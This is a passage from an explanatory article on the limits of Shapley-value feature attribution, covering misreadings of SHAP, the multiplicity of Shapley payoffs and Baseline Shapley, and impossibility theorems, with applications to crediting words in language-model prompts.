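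A positive value also doesn't show how to get a better result. Kumar and colleagues use the function f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with an average output of 0. At x = 1 the feature has a Shapley value of 2, but f is at its maximum there, so raising x further would lower the output. Similarly, a high value for the instruction "Answer briefly" doesn't mean that a stricter instruction would make the target answer more likely. Such misreadings are a practical risk. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

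### One model, many Shapley values

Sundararajan and Najmi object that the uniqueness of the Shapley value means little if analysts can apply it to the same model in many ways. In one of their examples, the model outputs y² and ignores the feature x. But in the data, x = 5 occurs only with y = 5, so knowing that x = 5 reveals y. If the payoff is the average output over the data that match the known features, x gets half the credit, 11.25 out of 22.5. Under the same payoff, all ten features of a model that predicts the progression of diabetes received some credit, although seven of them had no effect on its output.

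"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" recommends Baseline Shapley, in which every absent feature takes a fixed value. The paper proves that this is the only method that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the null player axiom and two conditions on how credit responds to numerical features. Replacing each missing word with an underscore follows the same idea. A word then gets no credit if adding it to any partial prompt leaves the model's output unchanged.

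Their theorem doesn't help with the choice of payoff, because it assumes a model whose output is already a number. It also doesn't specify a baseline, a freedom that Sundararajan and Najmi consider useful. If the baseline uses a rejected loan applicant's own age, age gets no credit, and the explanation focuses on things the applicant can change. Similarly, if every partial prompt to a language model includes the question, the question gets no credit, and the explanation focuses on the rest of the prompt.

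### Predicting the effect of a change

The most general objection is that Shapley values may not show how the model responds to small changes in a feature, for instance whether raising it raises or lowers the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the model can be any of a rich enough class of functions, methods that are complete and linear can't guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing. Complete is another word for efficient, and linear means that features that don't interact get the same credit as they would separately. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

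To prove this, Bilodeau and colleagues construct models that behave in any chosen way near the input, then adjust them far from it to give the feature any chosen credit. They also ran tests on five tabular datasets and three image collections. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of them, while simpler gradient-based methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

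The theorem assumes features with a continuous range, or at least more than a few values, so it doesn't directly cover players that are only present or absent. But such a player can still have a Shapley value near zero and a large leave-one-out effect, as "$350" did in the flight question. With 49 players, the leave-one-out effect has a weight of 1/49 in the Shapley value under any payoff. The credit for "$200" is even weaker evidence of what the model would do at $210, because that price never appears in the game.

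Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. This can take many evaluations when features are continuous. In one of their examples, detecting whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1% takes about 20,000. But measuring the leave-one-out effect of a single word in a prompt as written takes two model calls.
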